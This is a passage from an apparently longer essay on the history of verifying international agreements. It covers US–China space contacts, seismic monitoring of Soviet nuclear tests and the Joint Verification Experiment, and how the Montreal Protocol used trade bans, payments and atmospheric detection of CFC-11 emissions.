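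China completed its space station in 2022 without NASA, and no one can know whether American help would have sped up the work. Chinese capsules dock with a ring that closely resembles the Russian descendant of the Apollo-Soyuz design, but China and the United States have never tested whether an American capsule could use it. In November 2025 debris damaged a Chinese capsule's window, and its crew had to come home in another Chinese capsule, so the rescue problem that brought the Americans and Soviets together in 1970 still exists.

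The two countries also have separate plans for the Moon. The United States leads the Artemis programme with its allies, while China intends to land astronauts by 2030 and to build a research station there with Russia, which is also America's partner in Earth orbit.

Contact over satellite collisions has survived the Wolf Amendment, perhaps because a warning reveals almost nothing. Each side can already track the other's satellites from the ground. For years, when two satellites looked likely to collide, NASA wrote to the Chinese and asked them not to move theirs while the American one moved. On 1 October 2025 the Chinese space agency wrote first and offered to move its own satellite. Alvin Drew, who directs NASA's work on space sustainability, told a conference the next day that this had never happened before, according to *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*.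 The Space Review adds that the two countries have found it difficult to exchange such data.

Such messages do not restrain the military competition. Wall (2026) reports in *China just tested a mysterious satellite-smashing weapon in Earth orbit* that China tested an anti-satellite weapon in orbit in October 2026. CBS News reports in *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* (2026) that a US military official has confirmed a test.

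### Did joint flights improve relations?

People who worked on Apollo-Soyuz tended to think the flight had done some good. George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, said it had made a dangerous world a little less dangerous. Thomas Paine, who had run NASA during the first Moon landing, credited it with making the Soviet space programme more open.

The dates mostly suggest that the flight reflected good relations and did not create them. Arms talks began in 1969, before the Soviets accepted the docking proposal, and Nixon signed the first arms limits at the same 1972 summit as the space agreement. The thaw also ended soon after the flight. Within months, Soviet and Cuban involvement in Angola had turned Washington against détente, and in the mid-1970s the Soviets began a new round of anti-satellite tests. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that cooperation in space had usually resulted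 from good relations, with little evidence that it improved them. Nobody can rule out that relations would have been worse without it.

The space station does not fit that reading so well. Relations between Washington and Moscow have been worse since 2022 than they were in 1982, when the United States let the space agreement lapse, yet the station has kept operating. The European Space Agency's choices suggest why. In 2022 the agency ended its work with Russia on ExoMars, a Mars rover due to launch that autumn on a Russian rocket and land with Russian equipment, but it remained a partner with Russia on the station. The obvious difference is that Europe could pull out of ExoMars without endangering anyone in orbit. The station also had far more money and prestige invested in it, which could also explain why that partnership lasted.

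Physical dependence protected the station from a political break, but not from Russian military policy. In November 2021, Russia blew up one of its own satellites in a weapons test, and the debris forced the station's crew, including two Russians, to take shelter.

A fixed launch date may have helped Apollo-Soyuz in a similar way. Apollo Explorer contrasts the mission with the arms talks, which had no deadline. Once both sides had promised to fly in July 1975, the hardware schedule left little room to stall for political reasons. The Shuttle-Salyut plan had no such commitment, and the White House could drop it before anyone had built anything.

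Isaacman and the Russians have discussed shared technical standards for the separate stations that each country may build after the current one. That would be a return to the Apollo-Soyuz model, in which vehicles that work on their own have a common interface. This would reveal less and cost less than a shared station, but either side could withdraw as easily as the United States did in 1982.

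## Checking a rival's nuclear tests

A government checking whether a rival has kept to a limit on underground nuclear tests has to judge from vibrations in the ground, often recorded thousands of kilometres away. The Apollo-Soyuz engineers had an easier task, because they could check each other's work by fitting two metal rings together. American and Soviet scientists disagreed for three decades about how much the vibrations could prove.

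### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A buried explosion pushes on the surrounding rock equally in all directions and sends strong compression waves, called P waves, through the Earth's interior. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, which usually produces much stronger waves along the surface. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) compares an American nuclear test of August 1988 with an earthquake near the same site in Nevada. Seismometers in southern California recorded almost the same local magnitude for both, 5.6 and 5.7, but the earthquake's surface waves were about ten times as large.

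Seismologists can dismiss most events without that comparison. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) put over 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union down as earthquakes simply because they were too deep for a test or in an implausible place. Faint signals were not much of an obstacle either. In July 1985 an array of instruments in Norway picked up a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13.)

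Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. A state could set off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which spreads the force over the walls and can weaken the signal by a factor of 70. By the formula seismologists use for the Soviet test site, a hidden five-kiloton test would then look like an ordinary buried blast of about 17 tons. Nobody could secretly dig a cavity big enough for a test above ten kilotons. Most experts in 1988 thought a good seismic network inside the Soviet Union, with restrictions on where each side could test, could police a limit of around five kilotons. There was no convincing evidence that seismologists could identify a muffled test below one or two kilotons.

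Mining blasts also resemble small nuclear tests, and the world's mines and builders use about five million tons of explosive a year. But these blasts have caused fewer problems than seismologists had feared. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998) found in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* that the way miners fire their charges greatly weakens the seismic signal, so instruments detect only about one-hundredth as many blasts as would be expected from the tonnage.

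### Estimating the size of a test

The magnitude of an explosion is a logarithm of the size of its waves, so one extra unit means waves ten times as large. Seismologists relate it to the yield Y, in kilotons, by a straight line:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(Y).

They find a and b by measuring explosions of known size. Khalturin and colleagues give published values of a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for the Nevada test site, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

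A treaty of 1974 limited each side to 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a Soviet test exactly at the limit should have a magnitude of

4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08.

For years American analysts had a reliable line only for Nevada. Putting 6.08 into that line and solving for the yield gives

log₁₀(Y) = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, so Y ≈ 467 kilotons.

A lawful test therefore looks three times too large. The National Research Council quotes a second pair of published lines that gives about 420 kilotons, so the conclusion does not depend on one set of constants.

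The difference comes from the rock deep below the two sites. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock beneath it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so P waves lose little energy passing through it. Seismologists call the resulting gap in magnitude the bias. Surface waves largely avoid the hot rock, so they provide a check. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, calculated the yields of 33 Soviet tests from both kinds of wave. The Nevada line for P waves gave yields three to four times larger than those from surface waves.

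### The 1958 experts and the 1963 treaty

In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out how governments could police a ban on all nuclear tests. They agreed on a network of up to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They thought it could pick out underground explosions as small as about five kilotons, provided that inspectors could visit the sites of events the instruments could not identify. They had little evidence, because the United States had carried out only one contained underground test, Rainier, in Nevada in 1957.

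That autumn the Americans set off more underground tests in Nevada and found the signals weaker than expected. When American negotiators said the Geneva network would therefore miss more tests than the experts had thought, the Soviets suspected a retreat and refused to reopen the question. The negotiators did not know that the measurements, though accurate for Nevada, were a poor guide to the Soviet Union, where cold rock carries the signals better.

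The Soviets had evidence of this but did not share enough of it. In 1960 their delegation reported that 660 tons of ordinary explosive, fired underground in Kyrgyzstan, had produced as strong a signal as a five-kiloton bomb would under the conditions of Rainier. Albert Latter, an American physicist who had helped develop the idea of muffling a test in a cavity, rejected the claim "because they have not given any confirmatory details". Khalturin and colleagues think the bias explains the Soviet figure. A similar Soviet blast of 600 tons at Semipalatinsk in 1961 had a magnitude of 4.42, which corresponds to about four kilotons on the Nevada line. Latter was probably wrong to reject the claim, though the Soviets had not given him the data behind it.

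The negotiators then argued about how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year. The Americans first asked for about 20 on Soviet territory and had come down to seven by early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev had offered two or three in December 1962, believing Washington would accept that many. The Soviet side would not discuss what inspectors could do, or how large an area they could search, until Washington accepted its number, so it was unclear what either side's number of inspections would involve.

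The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on banning underground tests. The treaty they signed on 5 August 1963 banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without entering the others' territory. Both superpowers went on developing new warheads through underground tests.

### How lawful tests looked like violations

The threshold treaty of July 1974 was supposed to limit underground testing without inspectors, but the US Senate did not consent to it for 16 years. Senators hesitated because they doubted that Americans could measure Soviet tests accurately. Under the treaty's protocol, the two sides would exchange data that would have improved the measurements, including geological data and the results of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. Critics also pointed out that nobody could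 independently check the yields the Soviets would report.

Both governments said they would respect the limit anyway. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Evernden, a government seismologist who had helped discover the bias in the early 1970s, blamed the correction that Washington used. He and Marsh write that the government refused to accept any bias until 1977 and then chose a correction of 0.2, although the evidence pointed to at least 0.4. The effect on the lawful 150-kiloton test is large:

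| Correction subtracted from 6.08 | Yield read from the Nevada line |
|---|---|
| None | About 470 kilotons |
| 0.2 | About 260 kilotons |
| 0.4 | About 150 kilotons |

Evernden had a professional stake in the argument, but the Office of Technology Assessment reached much the same conclusion. It noted that expert panels had repeatedly told the government to increase the correction, and that officials had done so several times. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 still had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out above the limit.

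Random error produces some of these results, because even with no bias, roughly half of all tests exactly at the limit will measure above it. American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning the true yield is between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. Combining three independent methods, each with that uncertainty, would reduce it to a factor of about 1.5 (2^(1/√3)).

Random error also does little to help a country cheat, because the country cannot predict whether a test will measure too high or too low. If the uncertainty is a factor of two, a 225-kiloton test has about a one in eight chance of measuring below 150 kilotons, and three such tests have about a one in 500 chance of all doing so. The bias did more damage because it pushed every estimate in the same direction, so taking more measurements of the same kind could not remove it.

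Even after correcting for a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated yields of 155 to 195 kilotons for the largest Soviet tests after 1978, above the 150-kiloton limit. They suggested that a slightly larger bias, the rock or the formula might explain the excess. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the overall pattern was consistent with the limit.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

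In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. The US government had never had instruments there. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests the previous August and was pressing Washington to do the same, so it had a political reason to show that outsiders could check on its testing. Seismologists from the University of California at San Diego did the fieldwork.

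The agreement also provided for chemical explosions of known size, to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves. In September 1987 Soviet and American scientists fired three, two of nine tons and one of 20. The nine-ton shots had magnitudes of about 3.1, the same as the Semipalatinsk formula predicts for a five-kiloton bomb muffled in a cavity. The 20-ton shot blew out of the ground and produced a weaker signal. One station 255 kilometres away recorded a ten-ton explosion clearly even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

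The exchange also ran in the other direction. A ten-ton charge of TNT exploded beneath Nevada's Black Rock Desert on 29 April 1988, according to the Black Rock Desert Wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment*.

The Soviets let the Americans learn a good deal about the local geology but not record Soviet weapon tests. When testing resumed in February 1987, they reportedly made the Americans switch off their recorders during each explosion. The stations could therefore improve estimates of the bias, but they could not measure how large any Soviet weapon was. The project showed that American instruments could operate deep inside the Soviet Union, on terms the Soviet authorities would accept, before the two governments had agreed on anything similar.

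### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred to measure Soviet tests at the test site, with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled parallel to the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up and short-circuits it. Electronics at the surface record how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave. A larger explosion drives a faster wave, so engineers who know the properties of the rock can calculate the yield. American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons.

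At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try out their methods at each other's test sites. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an American test on 17 August 1988, and 45 American scientists, diplomats and nuclear experts watched the Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both teams set up their own monitoring equipment at both tests, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The Soviet news agency TASS gave the yield at Semipalatinsk as 100 to 150 kilotons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Monitors Soviet A-Test*.

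Because yields were measured independently at both sites, seismologists could compare the signals directly, and the comparison confirmed the bias. The Americans also gained new information. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* quotes one of them as saying that nobody on the American side had seen Soviet yields or rock cores before. The Nevada test cost $25 million, within the usual range of $10 million to $60 million for tests at the site.

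The White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive (statement held by the Reagan Library, 1988). The physicist Frederick Lamb considered it more intrusive than seismology. He is plainly right in one respect, because CORRTEX requires foreigners and their equipment at the test site for every explosion it measures. CORRTEX also cannot detect an unannounced test. A few months before the White House statement, the Office of Technology Assessment had argued that seismic methods could match CORRTEX once each test site had been calibrated with a few explosions of known size.

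The scientific gain was probably smaller than the political one. Evernden and others had demonstrated the bias more than 15 years earlier, but their evidence relied on inferences that a suspicious official could reject. A measurement that Americans made themselves beside a Soviet bomb was harder to dismiss. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Some of those contacts continued in the warhead work of the 1990s.

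New protocols then allowed each side to use the cable method on the other's tests above 50 kilotons and to send inspectors to those above 35. On 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously approved the threshold treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. The Soviet Union carried out its last test that October, seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so the Americans never used the new checks on a Soviet explosion.

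The Senate's consent also casts doubt on how much of an obstacle verification had really been. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Bush administration said when it submitted the treaties that it needed an undefined period of experience with them before it would consider further limits. Officials who want to keep testing can always ask for better verification. Some of the American doubts were sincere, since the uncertainty was real, but anyone who wanted the treaty could have used the bias correction.

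### When a check reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives a general explanation for why rivals so seldom agree to be inspected. A deal has to be transparent enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but secure enough that what inspectors learn does not help the other side win a war. If any inspection good enough to catch cheating also reveals too many targets, no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off without the arms race.

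Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Suppose a state has promised not to arm. In each period it can try to do so secretly at a cost k, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. Success is worth G to the cheat, compared with what it would get after being caught. S is the total benefit of the deal, which the cheat can lose. Ignoring the small discount for later periods, the promise is worth keeping if

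[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the chance of exposure times what the state loses, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. For example, with λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, G = 10 and S = 2, the temptation is 0.8, and τ must be at least one third. If satellites, seismometers and spies give the rival that chance of detecting the attempt, neither side needs inspectors. If they give only a one-in-ten chance, the state has to open itself up to inspection, and then the danger of exposing targets matters.

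The 1963 treaty fits this well. Fallout and flashes revealed tests in the atmosphere, so that ban needed no inspectors, while a ban on underground tests seemed to need people who could go to any suspicious spot in the Soviet Union. Such visits could have exposed military secrets. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States, far fewer than Americans had feared, and it protected them partly by keeping their locations secret. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between verification and secrecy in the years between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses and France insisted on them. The great powers did limit their battleships, which spies could count without inspections.

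Khrushchev's offer of two or three inspections is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because a state that feared for its missile bases should have refused them all. He may have thought that so few visits, under conditions still to be negotiated, would reveal little. He also presented the offer as a concession to help President Kennedy win over the Senate, which suggests that domestic politics mattered more than military secrets at that stage. Coe and Vaynman answer this kind of objection by arguing that sceptics at home are hard to satisfy because the other side cannot accept the inspections that would reassure those sceptics.

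The location of the visits helps explain why the 1988 experiment succeeded where the earlier talks had failed. The Americans went to one test site, whose position they had known for decades, and measured an explosion that the Soviets had scheduled. By then satellites had also photographed most of what the Soviet Union had hidden in 1963. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power since the earlier talks, wanted agreements, and he may have mattered as much as the site. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a precedent for joint work on ways to check AI agreements.

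### The global network, and testing in 2026

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network is planned to have 337 stations and laboratories, most of which are working. They detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. The plan includes 170 seismic stations, about as many as the Geneva experts proposed for land in 1958. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton.

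Once the treaty is in force, inspectors could search the site of a suspicious event if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approved. Thirty years after its adoption, the treaty has still not taken effect. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) counts 179 ratifications, but the treaty needs ratification by every country on a specified list. Of those countries, China and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

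The large nuclear powers have nevertheless observed a voluntary halt to testing since the 1990s. *30 years later* (2026), from the international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons IPPNW, says that every signatory is complying with the ban, but this is now disputed. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that President Trump accused Russia and China of already conducting tests, which both deny, and that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. In November 2026 Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, warned that a new test by any country could set off a "domino effect", according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026).

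The instruments may not be able to show whether the accusation is true. They would almost certainly have detected an unmuffled test of several kilotons, but a very small test, or one muffled in a cavity, might look like a mining blast or not register at all. A visit to the site could provide better evidence, but no treaty in force gives anyone the right to make one.

The United States and Russia paused New START missile inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia halted them in 2022, before visits had restarted, and they can no longer resume under the treaty, which expired on 5 February 2026. Each government still watches the other's missile silos and submarine bases by satellite, but satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

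## The Montreal Protocol: phasing out a product with trade rules and payments

Under the Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, nearly every country has given up the main gases that destroy the ozone layer. The governments that signed it relied on national reports of production and trade, and on a ban on trade with countries that stayed out. They did not plan to check one another by measuring gases that had drifted across borders, although this is possible, as it is with nuclear fallout. In 1990 they added payments to poorer members.

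### From refrigerators to the ozone hole

Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all poisonous. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found a replacement that was neither toxic nor flammable. It was the first commercial chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), and DuPont sold it as Freon. By the mid-1980s the world made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year, for aerosol sprays, refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foam and the solvents that cleaned electronic parts. DuPont was the largest producer, with about a quarter of the market. Its main competitors were European, including ICI in Britain, Hoechst in West Germany and Atochem in France. Japan and the Soviet Union had plants too.

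CFCs react with almost nothing, so they stay in the air for decades. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what eventually happens to them. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine is not used up when it breaks down ozone, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

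The idea that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer was still a hypothesis, and the forecasts kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences projected an eventual global ozone loss of about 16 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The United States had banned CFCs from most aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community cut aerosol use by 30 per cent and capped its production capacity well above actual output. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised research and cooperation but set no limits.

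Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the early 1970s. No model had predicted it. American satellite data confirmed that the loss covered the whole continent.

When delegates met in Montreal in September 1987, they knew that CFCs were building up in the air, that chlorine destroys ozone in the laboratory and that there was an ozone hole over Antarctica, but not what had caused the hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others proposed changes in the winds or in solar activity. Nobody had yet established a loss of ozone over populated regions. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because its cause was unsettled. But the hole probably had some effect on the ministers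 who instructed them, since newspapers had covered it heavily.

On 30 September 1987, two weeks after the treaty was adopted, scientists announced evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone over Antarctica. They had sent research aircraft from southern Chile into the ozone hole that August and September, and found that ozone dropped where chlorine monoxide rose. In March 1988 a panel of over 100 scientists reported that ozone had also fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere since 1969.

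### Bargaining among producers

The Americans first proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. The European Community offered a cap near existing capacity, which would have left its producers room to grow. Commercial interests explain much of the difference between these positions. The 1978 aerosol ban had shrunk the American industry, which sold mostly at home, while European companies exported about a third of what they made. Europeans suspected that American firms had substitutes ready and wanted a treaty to create a market for them, while Americans suspected that Europe was protecting its exports.

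Delegates settled on a cut of one half by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to limit both production and consumption, and defined consumption as

production + imports − exports.

A limit on production alone would have preserved Europe's lead as an exporter, because countries without spare capacity could not have expanded to compete.

DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reliable evidence showed they were harmful. For years it argued that no such evidence existed, and around 1980 it dropped most of its research on substitutes. In September 1986 it announced that it would support an international limit. The usual cynical explanation is that DuPont expected to profit from substitutes, which were more expensive and harder to make, while small competitors selling cheap CFCs would lose their business. Another explanation is that domestic regulation was coming anyway, and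 a treaty would at least bind DuPont's foreign competitors too. The Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to force a decision on CFCs.

The timing fits neither explanation perfectly. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the company would not stop producing CFCs. Less than three weeks later, after the panel's report on the Northern Hemisphere, DuPont said it would phase them out. A company that only wanted to sell substitutes would have had no reason to refuse the senators. But the report also exposed DuPont to lawsuits and made tighter rules almost certain, so the reversal does not prove that its motives had changed. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, which made all these choices easier.

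The Soviet five-year plan, which was law, already included new CFC plants that a freeze at 1986 levels would have made useless. The delegates wrote a clause for this case without naming any country. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* allowed a member to add to its 1986 baseline the output of plants that were under construction or contract before 16 September 1987, if its national legislation had provided for them before January 1987. The member had to finish the plants by the end of 1990 and keep its consumption below 0.5 kilograms a head. For the Soviet Union, with about 280 million people, that meant a ceiling of about 140,000 tonnes. The concession expired automatically and was modest, since Americans used more than a kilogram each.

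Japan worried about CFC-113, the solvent its electronics industry depended on. The treaty accommodated Japan by limiting a weighted total of the gases and letting each government choose which to cut. Each gas was weighted by its power to destroy ozone, with CFC-12 at 1.0 and CFC-113 at 0.8, so a country that gave up one tonne of CFC-12 could keep 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these gases per person could postpone the cuts for ten years.

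### Tightening the schedule

| Meeting | Limit on the main CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, a 20 per cent cut from 1993, a 50 per cent cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

The 1987 text initially only froze halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers, at 1986 levels. It let producers exceed their 1986 output by up to 10 per cent to meet the basic needs of developing members (FCDO 1990).

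The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers without each country ratifying the change. Under most treaties, each tighter limit would need a new agreement that every parliament could refuse or delay. Under the Protocol, such a change is called an adjustment, and it binds every member about six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members first try to agree on adjustments by consensus, but a two-thirds majority can impose one on the rest. Since 1990, that majority has had to include majorities of both the developing and the developed members voting. Members have never needed to vote on an adjustment. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen adjustments took effect on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting.

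Governments that accept this procedure agree to limits they have not yet seen. They have some protection, because expert panels report at least every four years on the science, the effects of ozone loss and the technical options. The technical panel included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who knew which alternatives worked in a factory. These engineers had commercial interests, but their companies often wanted to replace CFC solvents that were about to become scarce, and the panel's reports repeatedly showed that faster cuts were possible. Electronics firms, for example, found that they could clean many circuit boards with water or change their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

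From about 1988, more than a dozen competing producers, including DuPont and ICI, jointly paid for toxicity tests on the leading substitutes and shared the results, but each kept its own manufacturing process secret. They all needed regulators to approve the new chemicals, whereas a cheaper manufacturing process would give one company an advantage over the others.

### Why the trade ban made joining worthwhile

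From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. They later extended the ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members when it calculated its consumption, so those exports counted against its own allowance.

The economist Scott Barrett argued that these rules changed the game that governments were playing. Without them, each country would benefit from the others' cuts whether or not it made any, so each would prefer to stay out. Suppose that staying out saves a country 3 a year, because it avoids the expense of switching, but costs it 0.5 a year in lost trade for each member. If n countries have joined, staying out is worth

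3 − 0.5n.

With five members, staying out is worth 0.5, so the country stays out. With six it is worth zero, and with seven it is worth −0.5, so the country does better to join. Each new member makes staying out worse for the countries still outside. The two stable outcomes are that almost nobody joins or that everybody does, and the negotiators had to get past the tipping point between them. The treaty therefore took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. With eleven members, staying out is worth −2.5.

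The sum assumes that a ban costs the members nothing, which is too generous. Take 20 countries and let trade between any two be worth 0.5 to each. A country that joins when n others are already in pays 3 to switch and loses its trade with the 19 − n still outside. Joining is then worthwhile only if

0.5n > 3 + 0.5(19 − n),

which requires thirteen others instead of seven. A trade ban works best, then, when the first members already include most of the large markets, as they did here. The threat must also be believable. Barrett's answer was that members would want to carry it out, because otherwise CFC factories would move to the countries outside and the members' sacrifice would achieve little.

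The record is consistent with his argument but cannot prove it. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, joined in 1992. Members rarely had to use the ban against anyone, which could mean that the threat worked or that countries joined for other reasons.

### Paying poorer countries

China and India used few CFCs in 1987, but they planned to supply refrigerators to more than a third of the world's people. With large home markets and little foreign trade, they had less to fear from a trade ban. If such a country loses only 0.02 a year per member by staying out, it is better off outside until 150 others have joined. A payment of 2 a year for joining lowers that threshold to 50.

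In London in 1990, the protocol's members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The White House at first refused to contribute new money, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. The London text states that the fund does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems.

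Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund's Executive Committee. Projects go through three UN agencies and the World Bank, or directly through donor governments, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*. By 2020 richer members had paid in more than $4 billion. The largest budget, agreed in 2023, was $965 million for three years.

The next budget is smaller. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new and the rest is unspent money. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat called this adequate. But the treaty's technical panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks, so the budget covers 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need.

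Russia also needed money, although it did not count as a developing country. In 1995 it told the other members that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. They could have cut off its trade, but they chose to pay, and Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000.

### The CFC-11 test

Each member reports its production, imports and exports once a year, and can ask the Secretariat to keep commercially sensitive figures confidential. A committee handles countries that miss their targets, usually by agreeing on a plan to catch up. The treaty provides no inspectors, but the fund could require audits where it paid to close a factory. China, for example, accepted $150 million in 1999 to end its CFC production in stages, with outside auditors checking the plants.

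By 2010 reported production of CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, was close to zero everywhere. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a chemist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and his colleagues reported that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, after 2012, which meant that somebody was making CFC-11 again.

The extra emissions took so long to notice because they changed the concentration only slightly. About 24,000 tonnes of CFC-11 add one part per trillion to the atmosphere, so the extra emissions added about half a part per trillion a year to a concentration that was then around 230 and had been falling by about two a year. Old refrigerators and buildings were also still legally giving off some 50,000 tonnes a year. Scientists needed several years of measurements to separate the new source from that background and from natural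 shifts in the winds.

Montzka's team could say only that the source was probably in eastern Asia. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam makers in ten Chinese provinces had told its investigators they used CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported, using measurements from stations downwind of China in South Korea and Japan, that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Researchers could not trace the rest because large parts of the world have no instruments close enough.

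China denied that its factories could explain so much, but it raided foam makers, prosecuted offenders and tightened its monitoring. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes, to 5,000, and the global total was back near its 2008–2012 average of about 52,000. Axios' *UN report* (2023) reported that UN scientists thought the fall had put the ozone layer's recovery back on course.

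The detection was partly luck, because scientists had built the stations in South Korea and Japan for research and they happened to be in the right place. Similar production in much of Africa or South America might have gone unnoticed. Eight years after the discovery, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. At Kigali, members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on several questions, including the terms for host countries.

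A similar discrepancy exists today for HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. Atmospheric measurements imply higher emissions than countries report. Members responded by encouraging governments to share their measurements voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

### Substitutes, and the contrast with carbon dioxide

Governments agreed to give up CFCs partly because they expected substitutes to let people keep using refrigerators, but in 1987 most uses had no substitute on sale. Chemists had identified candidates in the 1970s, and companies had shelved them because nobody would pay more for a new refrigerant while CFCs were cheap and legal. The treaty made CFCs scarce, which gave companies a reason to finish developing the substitutes. Negotiators needed good reason to think that replacements were possible at a bearable price. Whether frontier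 AI offers anything comparable is a separate question.

EPA economists estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and save it about $3.6 trillion through 2075, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even acting alone, the country would have saved about $1.4 trillion at the same cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses these figures to argue that the United States supported the treaty out of self-interest. If he is right, the trade ban Barrett describes explains why many other countries joined but not why the United States, the most important one, did. The figures depend on how economists value a life saved decades later, but the savings would exceed the cost even if the estimate were much too high.

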